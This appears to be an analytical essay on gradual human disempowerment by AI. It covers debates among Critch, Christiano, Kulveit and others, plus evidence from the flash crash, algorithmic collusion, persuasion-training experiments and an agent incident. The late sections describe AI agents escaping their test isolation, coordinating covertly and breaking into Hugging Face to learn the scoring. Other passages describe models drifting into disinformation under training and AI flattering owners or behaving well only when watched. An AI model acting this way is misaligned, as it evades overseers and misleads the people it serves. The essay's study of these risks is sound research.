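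Suppose a government's flood agency both builds defences and rescues people. Dramatic pictures of rescues bring it money, but preventing a flood doesn't, because nobody notices. The engineers who plan defences spend their time on emergencies, and some resign. Officials ask AI to make more of the decisions because people now seem slow and expensive. After some years nobody at the agency can check the AI's plans, and hiring people who could would take money from the next emergency. The AI still pursues the goals that officials gave it years before, even if the public's values have changed.

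Sahoo turns the loss of human ability into an equation. "Capacity" means officials' ability to question and change what the AI recommends:

*Next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions given to AI − 0.09 if officials leave their capacity unused)*

If officials give half the decisions to AI and don't practise making the rest, their capacity falls by 13% a year, leaving about 12% after 15 years. If they do keep practising, it falls by 4% a year, leaving about 54%. In a second equation, officials delegate more as public outrage grows and their capacity shrinks, which speeds up the decline. With the standard assumptions, Sahoo finds that capacity passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. This takes 40 to 50 years with slower rates of loss and 8 to 12 with faster ones.

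Sahoo argues that the conclusion is robust because all three versions end the same way. But capacity cannot grow in the first equation. Real governments can train officials and hire experts, while those in the equation can at best stop the decline. Any constant level of delegation, however small, eventually reduces capacity to almost nothing. The decline is therefore built into the equation, and the three versions test only how quickly it happens.

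The yearly losses of 8% and 9% are also uncertain. Sahoo draws them from studies of subjects as different as memory, outsourcing and prisons. One source reportedly found that professional skills decline by 5% to 15% a month without practice, which Sahoo converts to about 8% to 12% a year. But losses at that monthly rate would compound to between 46% and 86% a year.

The only historical test uses the US federal budget. Sahoo finds that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after adjusting for inflation, and didn't recover once the financial crisis had passed. He describes this as a fall from about 86% to about 52% of total federal spending, but those percentages imply a total budget of roughly $175 billion. The federal government spends trillions, so the percentages can only be shares of the programmes he selected. The figures might show that governments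 neglect prevention after a crisis, but they can't show that delegating decisions to AI destroys officials' ability to govern, because officials weren't delegating enough to AI to test that.

Sahoo acknowledges several of these limits. The model leaves out sudden reforms and revolutions, the evidence comes from one country, and outrage is treated as an outside input even though politicians and companies create it on purpose. The mechanism is still plausible, because people do lose skills they don't use. But the model doesn't show that the loss would be irreversible, and that claim needs the most support.

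### Small harms and a final shock

Kulveit and his co-authors describe institutions that keep working, perhaps better than ever, but stop serving people. Kasirzadeh instead describes an *accumulative* catastrophe in which institutions break. Small harms add up and leave society so weak that a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. She compares the process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

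Her main example is a scenario set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design dangerous pathogens. Governments watch their citizens constantly, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and political obstacles have kept a universal basic income from making up for the losses. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and rival American and Chinese blocs have split the world economy.

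Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. People have learned to distrust official information, so governments struggle to restore order. Faults in medical and communication systems, until then a nuisance, become dangerous. Countries are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

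The decisive event in MISTER is deliberate, since somebody orchestrates the cyberattack. But preventing that attack might achieve little, because a society in this condition could collapse after the next one. Christiano's breakdown also starts with a local shock, but it requires AI systems that seek influence, whereas MISTER requires only fragile systems that depend on one another.

MISTER also differs from the usual story, in which a single superintelligence with access to nearly everything causes the harm. In MISTER, separate AI systems each damage one part of society, and these effects interact. For example, unemployment makes people angrier, propaganda directs their anger, and governments respond with more surveillance, which people then resist. Society may partly recover along the way, so a few good years wouldn't show that the danger had passed.

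Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She argues that the modern world is much more connected, and points to COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. This connectedness explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. The world economy recovered from the pandemic, and survivors of a worse disaster might rebuild too.

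Kasirzadeh answers a second objection, that nobody could track so many interacting harms, by saying that this complexity is realistic and that researchers should look for warning signs and simulate how the harms combine. She leaves open how to identify the threshold beyond which society can't recover, and MISTER is a thought experiment without an estimate of its probability. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne need a more complicated model of how humanity might survive AI, because theirs leaves out some of the ways a catastrophe could happen.

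## Would the danger remain if every AI did what its owner wanted?

Many of the AI systems in these stories, including those that run the Production Web, are misaligned to some degree. If researchers learned to build AI that reliably tries to do what its owner wants, some of the stories might no longer be plausible.

In the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman argued that Critch's stories require a severe failure of intent alignment. They said an aligned adviser would warn its owner of a coming disaster, and an aligned company would keep working for its shareholders. Critch replied that each system could satisfy the people it answers to while the systems together displace humanity. Kulveit and his co-authors later defended a similar position in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

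The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy had already objected that Critch's management software wasn't aligned with the people who used it, so his stories described ordinary misalignment in many systems at once. She accepted that several aligned systems with different owners might produce a result that was bad for all the owners, but didn't think Critch's stories showed this. Critch asked her which decision in the stories was misaligned.

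### The chief executive that stops checking in

Christiano asked what happens to the shareholders. He argued that an aligned company would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, then pay out the proceeds or spend them as its shareholders wished. If food and oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. Competition explains why companies produce and save so much, but Christiano didn't see how it explains who gets the proceeds.

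Critch answered with a story about a board and its AI chief executive. At first the board corrects the AI's course in regular "alignment check-ins". The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement. Critch mentions antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors, as one obstacle.

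Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and thinks it unsafe to round "almost aligned" up to "aligned". Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero. The arithmetic is right, but it applies only to errors that compound. If a board notices a small mistake and corrects it the next quarter, the mistake doesn't compound, so Critch still has to show that competition prevents such corrections.

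Christiano considers an AI clearly misaligned if it keeps its board members happy while leading them further and further from what they want, or if it behaves well only when someone can check.

Critch and Christiano disagree partly about words, since both think the owners in the story end up badly served. Critch expects companies to adopt AI once it is reliable enough to help them against their rivals, a much lower standard than Christiano's. Christiano's standard excludes the drifting chief executive by definition, but it doesn't explain why a board under pressure would wait for a system that meets it. Christiano himself doubted that commercial incentives would be enough, because many customers would be reasonably happy with a system that only appeared to do a good job.

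Another commenter suggested that the two might be imagining different check-ins. If a small team could do one in a couple of days, the AI is only slightly misaligned, and competition causes most of the harm by making even two days too long a delay. If a check-in takes a large part of the effort that went into training the AI, the AI was seriously misaligned from the start.

Raising a company's share price also doesn't always serve its shareholders. The company can do it by poisoning the town where they live, trapping customers who also own its shares, or destroying a competitor in which they have invested. An AI system that faithfully served the share price would do all of these things.

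### Two loyal advisers

Critch describes the boards' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. Suppose two rival companies each have an AI adviser completely loyal to its own company. The numbers here are invented yearly profits.

| | B keeps its check-ins | B drops its check-ins |
|---|---|---|
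| **A keeps its check-ins** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 0, B earns 4 |
| **A drops its check-ins** | A earns 4, B earns 0 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by dropping its check-ins, and the same is true for B. If each adviser can choose only for its own company, both recommend dropping the check-ins, and more loyal advisers would do the same. Each company then earns 1 instead of 3.

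But a capable adviser could also propose a deal. One commenter asked Critch why the AI chief executives wouldn't all see the problem, explain it to their boards and start negotiating. Kosoy made the related point that an AI system that is bad at cooperating has a reason to redesign itself if it thinks there is even a small chance that its rivals will do the same.

Companies also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose each company would respond to a broken promise by never cooperating again. With these numbers, keeping the promise is then the better choice as long as there is at least a one-in-three chance of another round. This works only if each company can tell when the other has cheated and would survive being cheated once.

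A different commenter tried to construct a case in which nearly aligned systems fail at bargaining. Two systems each weight human values at 90% and control of resources at 10%. Training has taught them to settle on a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour, and the only one available is a ruthless contest that makes the Earth uninhabitable. The commenter gave two reasons to doubt the example. A system that tried to do what a person would approve of wouldn't choose that outcome, and systems that bargained so badly would probably also be bad at acquiring resources.

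### What it costs to look after people

If the companies or countries can't reach a deal, competition pushes people out only when looking after them is a serious handicap. Christiano thought the handicap was tiny. An investor who cares only about growth gains on one who also wants to live well, but very slowly.

Suppose the whole economy saves 99% of its returns, while one family saves 95% and spends the rest. If both earn the same return, the family's wealth grows at a rate about 4% lower than the economy's (0.04 divided by 0.99). When the economy has grown by a factor of *G*, and the family's growth rate is lower by a fraction *h*, the family has kept this much of its original share:

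*share kept = G^(−h)*

Christiano wrote that the family's share would fall by about half if the economy grew 10,000-fold. It would actually fall by about a third, to 0.69 of what it was. The correction helps his argument, because the share would halve only if the economy grew nearly 30-million-fold.

A larger handicap changes the result a great deal. The last row is based on Christiano's remark that the world currently saves only about 25%.

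| The family's growth rate | Share kept after the economy grows 10,000-fold | Growth in the family's own wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 4% lower (it saves 95%) | 0.69 | 6,900-fold |
| 10% lower | 0.40 | 4,000-fold |
| 50% lower | 0.01 | 100-fold |
| 75% lower (it saves 25%) | 0.001 | 10-fold |

A family that kept saving at today's rate would lose almost all of its share of the economy, though it would be ten times richer if prices stayed the same. Christiano's conclusion therefore holds for people who save nearly everything, which would be easy if 5% of their income paid for a very good life.

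Critch agreed that supporting people is only a small handicap in the long run. He worried about the early years, when a small advantage might decide who gets ahead. Christiano listed some things that could make the handicap large. Loyal AI might be harder to build than disloyal AI. Countries might cut taxes to compete for business, although today's taxes move far more from high savers to low savers than his example requires. Keeping the planet habitable might become very expensive, which he found implausible. He also thought war takes property from people much faster than this kind of competition does.

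### A subculture that others copy

Critch tried to show where a larger handicap could come from with a story about two cultures, A and B, that both have advanced AI and want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture forms that cares more about efficiency and power. Its automated companies make A more productive than B, but the change is too subtle to make the leaders of A and B meet and regulate it. By the time B feels threatened, A's leaders can no longer suppress the subculture, so B lets one of its own develop. Eventually even the members of the subcultures lose control.

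The AI in this story does what its users want, but the users don't care whether humanity survives. This makes the story a better test of whether alignment is enough than the Production Web, where the companies' objectives are faulty.

Christiano asked why the subculture would win, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest now to have influence later, and the savings calculation suggests they would lose little by it. Critch replied that their easiest way to gain influence would often be to copy the subculture's methods or buy shares in its companies, which would spread those methods. He added Wei Dai's idea that groups whose members all want the same thing may coordinate better than groups with mixed values.

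Christiano then asked for an example. Suppose America and China both make widgets. The widget industries could overwhelm the two countries only if they cooperated with each other better than the countries do. But an American company that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would lose to one that charged for them, and America would also want its companies to charge. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained by it. The two countries' loyal negotiators could presumably find such bargains too.

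The exchange ended without agreement. Christiano had asked where a group's advantage comes from, but copying explains only how an advantage spreads once a group has it. Critch's best answer was that simple goals are easier to agree on than complicated ones. That could be true, but nobody in the discussion had evidence of how large the effect would be.

### Warnings from loyal advisers

Shulman argued that if AI systems are aligned well enough not to lie blatantly about an approaching extermination, they will tell the leaders of the major powers that conflict or unregulated AI is likely to kill everyone, including those leaders. A handful of governments control most of the relevant industry and have the force to impose a slowdown. They have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. They could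 also give up a lot of growth and still be ahead of everyone else. Shulman noted that this would change if AI let small firms or countries catch up with the superpowers before anyone could stop them.

He accepted that competition matters, mainly because it leads people to give poorly aligned AI too much freedom. But he thought reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk.

Critch asked how confident Shulman was that the American and Chinese cultures wouldn't race to give up control, and gave his own estimates as of 2021. He put at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures each gradually reducing their control over AI this century until humanity unintentionally died out, and at most about 3% on a takeover by a single power. Both estimates had fallen considerably over the previous three years, because computer scientists were discussing such dangers more openly and governments were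 pressing to regulate the industry. By 2024, his estimate for gradually ceding control was far higher, at an additional 50%.

Shulman replied, without giving a percentage, that America and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even if their AI advisers were aligned, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

Another commenter proposed a version of the Flash War in which nobody knowingly takes such a risk and no AI is badly misaligned. Leaders hand military decisions to AI systems, wrongly believing the systems are very good at making them. The systems recommend automatic threats, sincerely expecting them to keep the peace, and the leaders agree. When something triggers the threats, the war moves too fast for people to stop, or the leaders decide their best chance is to leave the systems in charge. The systems are loyal throughout, but they are bad at bargaining and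 can't tell how determined the other side is.

Shulman doubted that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems, since an AI capable enough to control nuclear weapons should also be able to forecast the danger and report it. The commenter replied that leaders might see a system outperform people in many other fields and assume it was equally good at war. A rival's progress could also rush them, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. If leaders did judge their systems correctly, that might be because researchers had already learned to test whether AI systems can cooperate.

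Shulman's argument therefore holds only if AI is loyal and also competent, particularly at predicting the results of its own advice. That is reasonable to expect of a superintelligence but less certain for earlier systems, which may be the ones governments rely on when they decide how much to delegate.

### Whose AI is it?

The argument resumed in 2025 after *Gradual Disempowerment* came out. Later that year, Jan Kulveit complained in his essay *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* that people kept answering him by shifting the burden from one institution to another.

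Alignment researchers often told Kulveit that aligned AI would solve the problem. He answered that they were picturing a faithful AI servant running in someone's garage, but that the most capable systems will come from powerful companies and governments. By then, weaker AI will already have changed those institutions' goals. Technical success would not settle who the AI's *principal* is, meaning the person or body it acts for.

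Readers asked for a concrete story in which researchers had solved alignment and everyone still lost control. One answer was that power and luxury would distort people's wishes, so even someone with a perfectly obedient AI might use it to pursue goals they would once have rejected. Kulveit accepted that his argument matters most if no AI quickly seizes control first.

Tom Davidson, who has also studied AI-enabled coups, addressed this question in August 2025 in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He concluded that the most convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment argument either depend on misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in power. If AI does all the work, the income goes to the owners of capital, who by default are people. They can have loyal AI invest for them, and as customers they still influence what culture AI produces.

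Davidson also couldn't see how the heads of the American and Chinese governments and the leading AI companies, perhaps a few dozen people, would lose their power. They would have truthful AI to warn them and strong personal reasons to reach an agreement with each other. He guessed that, with alignment solved, a future in which all humans lose power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

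Davidson thinks aligned AI would probably prevent an outcome where everyone is disempowered, but most people could still lose nearly all their influence while a few owners kept theirs. He found the paper's argument much more convincing as an account of this second outcome. Nobody would have to seize power, because the owners could let markets and culture take their course.

Kulveit replied that the answer depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wishes in a way that isn't terrible, he thought the danger remains even for the few. If it means that an AI does what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, he agreed that the danger goes away, but only because that definition assumes the problem is already solved.

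Kulveit expects institutions' AI to serve the institutions rather than the people who nominally run them. His example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings had a lot of say over the customs duties that its predecessors collected, and could spend the money. Today's officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he decides nothing. If an American government AI served the state in the same way, Kulveit thinks officials would end up approving whatever it proposed. If it served the president personally, it would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and citizens and the rest of the government would resist.

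Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI that really served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people.

Another commenter pointed out that kings didn't lose power smoothly, which weakens the royal example. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up power partly because they knew this. The closest AI equivalent would be a violent takeover in some countries followed by surrender in others.

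The same commenter thought persuasion had also mattered, because many of the best writers were commoners and aristocrats read them. But Louis XVI's court put up with Voltaire because few of its flatterers were as witty. If AI can make almost any message entertaining, people who want to keep human control might pay for only 1% of the AI writers and still make their case about as well as the other 99%.

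The two sides also disagreed about whether investments could protect people. A commenter on Kulveit's side noted that most people in America and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, so they could miss the fastest growth. In the savings calculation, that could raise the handicap from a few percent to 50% or more. Someone else replied that the law restricts AI systems at least as much. Davidson concluded that such rules would favour people who are allowed to invest over those who aren't, which is again concentration of power among humans.

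A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* asks which of two claims the paper's authors are making. The first is that most people would never get an AI that represents them, even if providing one cost nothing extra. The second is that people would lose control even if everyone had one. Kulveit's replies mostly support the first claim, while Critch's story about the boards supports the second.

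One defender of the paper imagined an ordinary person asking for help from a wise, well-behaved AI that is honest with its user but answers to someone else. The AI politely confirms that people are losing their influence and that only a massive reform of government could stop this. It then says it can't advise on anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and its overseers are watching. It offers mental health advice instead.

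### Truthful AI that nobody sells

Davidson also tried to build the best case for disempowerment with alignment solved. In this story, companies know how to make truthful AI but stop offering it, because customers prefer systems that flatter them and their political side, and because truthful systems make the companies look bad. Governments want AI that justifies their competition with other countries. A company that can't admit to selling flattery may also deceive its own staff and owners, so nobody gets a warning they trust.

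A few people still use truthful AI, and they could invest well enough to keep their share of the world's wealth. But that share might be less than 1%, and these users will lose any vote on how to use the resources of space.

Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though still not very likely. AI has to be truthful about things customers can check, and that habit might extend to other subjects. Employees would also want honest answers for their own use. This story challenges Shulman's most important assumption, that advisers who *could* warn their leaders would do so. That depends on what leaders and customers choose to buy, which alignment research doesn't determine.

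Negotiation could also fail for technical reasons. In another of Davidson's stories, where AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power, two countries each want proof that the other's AI will keep its promises. That would require one country's AI to inspect the other's training data and code. The second country refuses because the inspecting AI might leak its secrets and hasn't been verified yet either. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems avoid this problem by jointly designing Consensus-1 to enforce their treaty. This solution assumes that each can check what the other contributes.

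Davidson doubted that AI could stay only somewhat misaligned for long. Millions of fast AI researchers would be working on alignment for years while people were losing influence. If those systems were loyal enough to make progress, they would make their successors even more loyal. If they were disloyal enough to sabotage the work, the story would become an ordinary AI takeover. He allowed that partial misalignment might last if alignment gets harder as AI becomes more capable, or if fewer and fewer people want to pay for it.

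### The premises each side needs

| Question | Alignment is enough if | The danger remains if |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the AI serve? | People, or leaders who share their interest in survival | Companies and states whose interests can differ from everyone's |
| What does it do without being asked? | It warns of slow dangers, and its owner believes it | It follows instructions and tells its owner what he likes to hear |
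| What does protecting people cost? | A few percent of growth | Enough to lose to competitors who don't bother |
| Can rivals make a deal? | There are few of them, and they can check on one another | There are many, or they can't verify promises |

Christiano relies mostly on the claim that protecting people takes few resources, and Shulman on the claim that a few governments can make a deal. Either could be enough alone. If protection takes almost no resources, people can keep most of their share without a treaty, and if a treaty is easy to enforce, they can be protected even if that takes far more. Critch's argument therefore works only if both claims are false. He plausibly explains why companies might not reach a deal, but he hasn't shown that protecting people takes many resources.

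Kulveit's objection applies to both protections. If the most capable systems serve institutions, people may have neither the investments nor the negotiators that Christiano and Shulman rely on. But to show that *everyone* loses control, Kulveit also has to explain why the people at the top couldn't redirect their own institutions' AI, and his example of the King doesn't establish that.

He also assumes that institutions serve people reasonably well today because they need people. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* (2026) objects that the paper's framework works only if institutions are already aligned enough for people to correct them. Where they aren't, an AI that faithfully served the institution could leave people worse off as soon as it was installed.

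## Have failures without a decision-maker been observed?

Humans have not yet permanently lost control of an economy, so the evidence for agentless stories consists of smaller failures that resemble parts of them. In one of the best documented, in 2010, prices on the US financial markets collapsed and recovered in about half an hour.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the US regulators the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the crash. According to its summary, reprinted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), investors were already nervous that day about European government debt. The trouble began with the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, standing offers to buy it had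 shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program sold all the contracts in 20 minutes, whereas the company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts in an earlier sale of similar size, which it carried out partly by hand.

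High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell extremely fast, probably bought many of the first contracts. They seldom hold more than a few thousand at once, so they soon began selling, often to one another. Their trades raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Suppose 30,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, making the program's target for the next minute 2,700. If traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume reached 60,000, the target would double to 5,400, even though no new buyer had appeared. The program in effect used trading volume as a proxy for willing buyers, and the proxy failed because other machines were reacting to the sale.

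| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders start selling too, and the E-Mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then begins to recover |
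| About 3:00 | Most shares are back to normal prices |

Across the market, the main indices fell 5–6% within minutes, on top of earlier losses. They finished the day about 3% down.

The five-second pause ended the fall in the E-Mini by giving buyers time to return. Pauses had the opposite effect on some individual shares, because many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had safeguards that stopped their own systems when prices moved too far. Each firm's decision to stop was sensible, but when many stopped at once, some shares had almost no buyers left. A few traded at a penny, and others at $100,000. The exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, called for similar brief pauses in every market, and the SEC had already announced automatic halts for all S&P 500 shares.

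Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit" (*Crash Cart*, 2010). *The Flash Crash*, an analysis of the exchange's trading records, found that high-frequency traders behaved on 6 May just as they had on the three previous days. They didn't start the crash, though their selling added to it.

But some people did make choices that mattered. The fund chose a program that ignored prices. A British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, later admitted to manipulating the E-Mini that day (CFTC, *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay*, 2016). His software placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, which made sellers seem more numerous than they were. These orders made up 20–29% of all offers to sell. He cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time, a minute before the steepest fall began, but the court found they had contributed to an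 extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed" to the sell-off.

If the fund had set a minimum price, or Sarao had not placed his false orders, the crash might not have happened. But another large sale in a nervous market could have set off the same reaction, so the crash raises the same problem as the Uber accident. It also shows that automated systems can follow their owners' instructions and still produce, within minutes, a result that almost none of the owners wanted.

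The crash is poor evidence that such a result could be permanent, because the exchange had a rule for stopping the market and the authorities could cancel trades afterwards. The two countries in Critch's Flash War have no such rule and no authority that could reverse the damage.

### High prices without an agreement

Pricing software can cause a slower harm that no one planned. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) describes an experiment, now mainly of historical interest, in which simple learning programs set prices for competing simulated firms. The programs learned by trial and error which prices earned the most. They couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they typically settled on prices well above the competitive level. If one program cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while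 before prices gradually rose again, which made undercutting unprofitable.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) extended earlier work on algorithmic collusion to language models, mainly GPT-4. The models quickly reached high prices, and harmless-looking changes to their instructions affected how high the prices went. This shows that a language model can behave this way, but because GPT-4 came out in 2023, it doesn't show how often current models do.

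Some evidence also comes from real markets. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both seemed to have adopted pricing software. They had to infer adoption from changes in how stations set prices.

These results only partly fit the Production Web, where companies can't agree to hold back. The pricing programs did hold back, without a contract or treaty, because each could see the others' prices and respond. This supports Christiano's and Shulman's view that AI systems can keep a bargain. It also partly supports Critch, because the bargain benefited the firms at their customers' expense. But customers can still complain and governments can still ban the software, and none of this work tests whether people could lose the power to do so.

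### Training models to win over an audience

Competition might also change how an AI system behaves. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience with sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of every text, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons.

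The researchers told the models to stay truthful. After training, they used GPT-4o to look for harmful content in messages about items the models hadn't seen. The table shows the results of the second method.

| Share of messages containing | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading product claims | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
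| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

*Moloch's Bargain* reports that nine of its ten measures of misalignment got worse after training. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. Another example is a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The largest increase in the paper's summary, 188.6% more disinformation, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts.

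The link between winning and misleading people is weaker than the title suggests. With the first training method, Qwen's rate of misleading product claims rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but its pitches were barely more successful. Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate. El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. This shows that training made the pitches more persuasive, but not that false claims were the reason.

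During training, each message also competed only with another draft by the same model. A monopoly that trained its software on customers' choices could get the same result. The experiment therefore supports Christiano's argument about measurable targets more directly than Critch's argument about competition. To test Critch's argument, researchers would need to check whether a company that refused to train its models this way lost business to those that did, and include the penalties for deceiving customers. El and Zou note that some of the false claims could break US consumer law, but nobody in the simulation could sue.

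### Sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), by Piatti and colleagues, tested whether AI agents can avoid using up a shared resource. Five agents fished in a simulated lake that held at most 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they left doubled each month up to that limit. They could take 10 tonnes each, or 50 in total, every month indefinitely. If each took 12, the lake would hold 80 tonnes at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, too little for everyone to take 12 again.

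Most of the models Piatti and colleagues tested emptied the lake or one of two similar resources. Even the best model sustained its resource in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when they could talk to each other, or when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. Only the most powerful models had much success, which suggests the problem might shrink as AI improves.

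A later experiment makes that less certain. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had agents decide how much to pay into a shared fund and whether to pay to punish those who gave little. Some ordinary language models cooperated consistently, but models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, often kept their money and relied on the others' contributions. These models are also now out of date, and the game used a shared fund rather than a shared resource.

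Both experiments support the claim that agents can pursue reasonable goals and still produce a result that is bad for all of them. They don't show that such a result would last. The researchers could reset the lake, whereas in the Production Web nobody outside the economy can restart it. The agents also lacked the courts and enforceable contracts that real companies have.

### The agents at Hugging Face

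In July 2026, a large group of AI agents caused harm outside a simulation. OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI hadn't approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

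Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents which are safe individually may not be safe as a group. Their guide covers groups of agents controlled by one organisation, and they leave competitive markets for later work because coordination is harder there. The agents at Hugging Face were an example of the easier case, since one company ran them all, but that company still failed to keep them apart.

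The incident is evidence that AI agents can coordinate in large numbers without a person arranging it. Christiano's story of a general breakdown depends on similar coordination, since each system rebels because it expects others to. But in his account either nearly all the systems join in or nearly all behave, whereas in this incident around 500 of the 1,200 agents stayed out. In METR's judgement, there is also no sign that the agents wanted lasting power. And because they all worked for one company, the incident is weak evidence about whether systems from rival companies would cooperate.

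The attack isn't a clean example of an agentless failure either, because the agents broke in on purpose. It also didn't last. Hugging Face disclosed it within days, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents, moved to contain them, and later paused some of its training.

### Conversations with a chatbot

The gradual disempowerment argument is partly about people handing over their judgment. *Who's in Charge?* looks for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic wrote it with three others, including Raymond Douglas, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models classify the conversations. On a test set, over 95% of the main model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

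Sharma and his co-authors define *situational disempowerment* as having false beliefs about reality, making value judgments that don't reflect one's own values, or acting against those values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a plan to clear a local forest. A chatbot could convince her that the forest is scrubland when it isn't. It could push her to judge that jobs matter more than wildlife, contrary to her own values. Or it could write a public comment for her that misstates her position.

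A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the study mostly measures the potential for each kind of harm. It also counts signs that harm had occurred, such as a user returning to say that a message the chatbot wrote "wasn't me".

| What may be distorted | An example of severe potential | Share of conversations with severe potential | Share with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
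| Value judgments | The user relies on the chatbot for moral judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None detected |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but chatbots have many users. Sharma and his co-authors calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe potential of any kind, at about 8%. The rate was below 1% in software development, which accounted for around 40% of use. The signs of actual harm probably understate how often it occurs, because someone who regrets following the chatbot's advice may never tell it.

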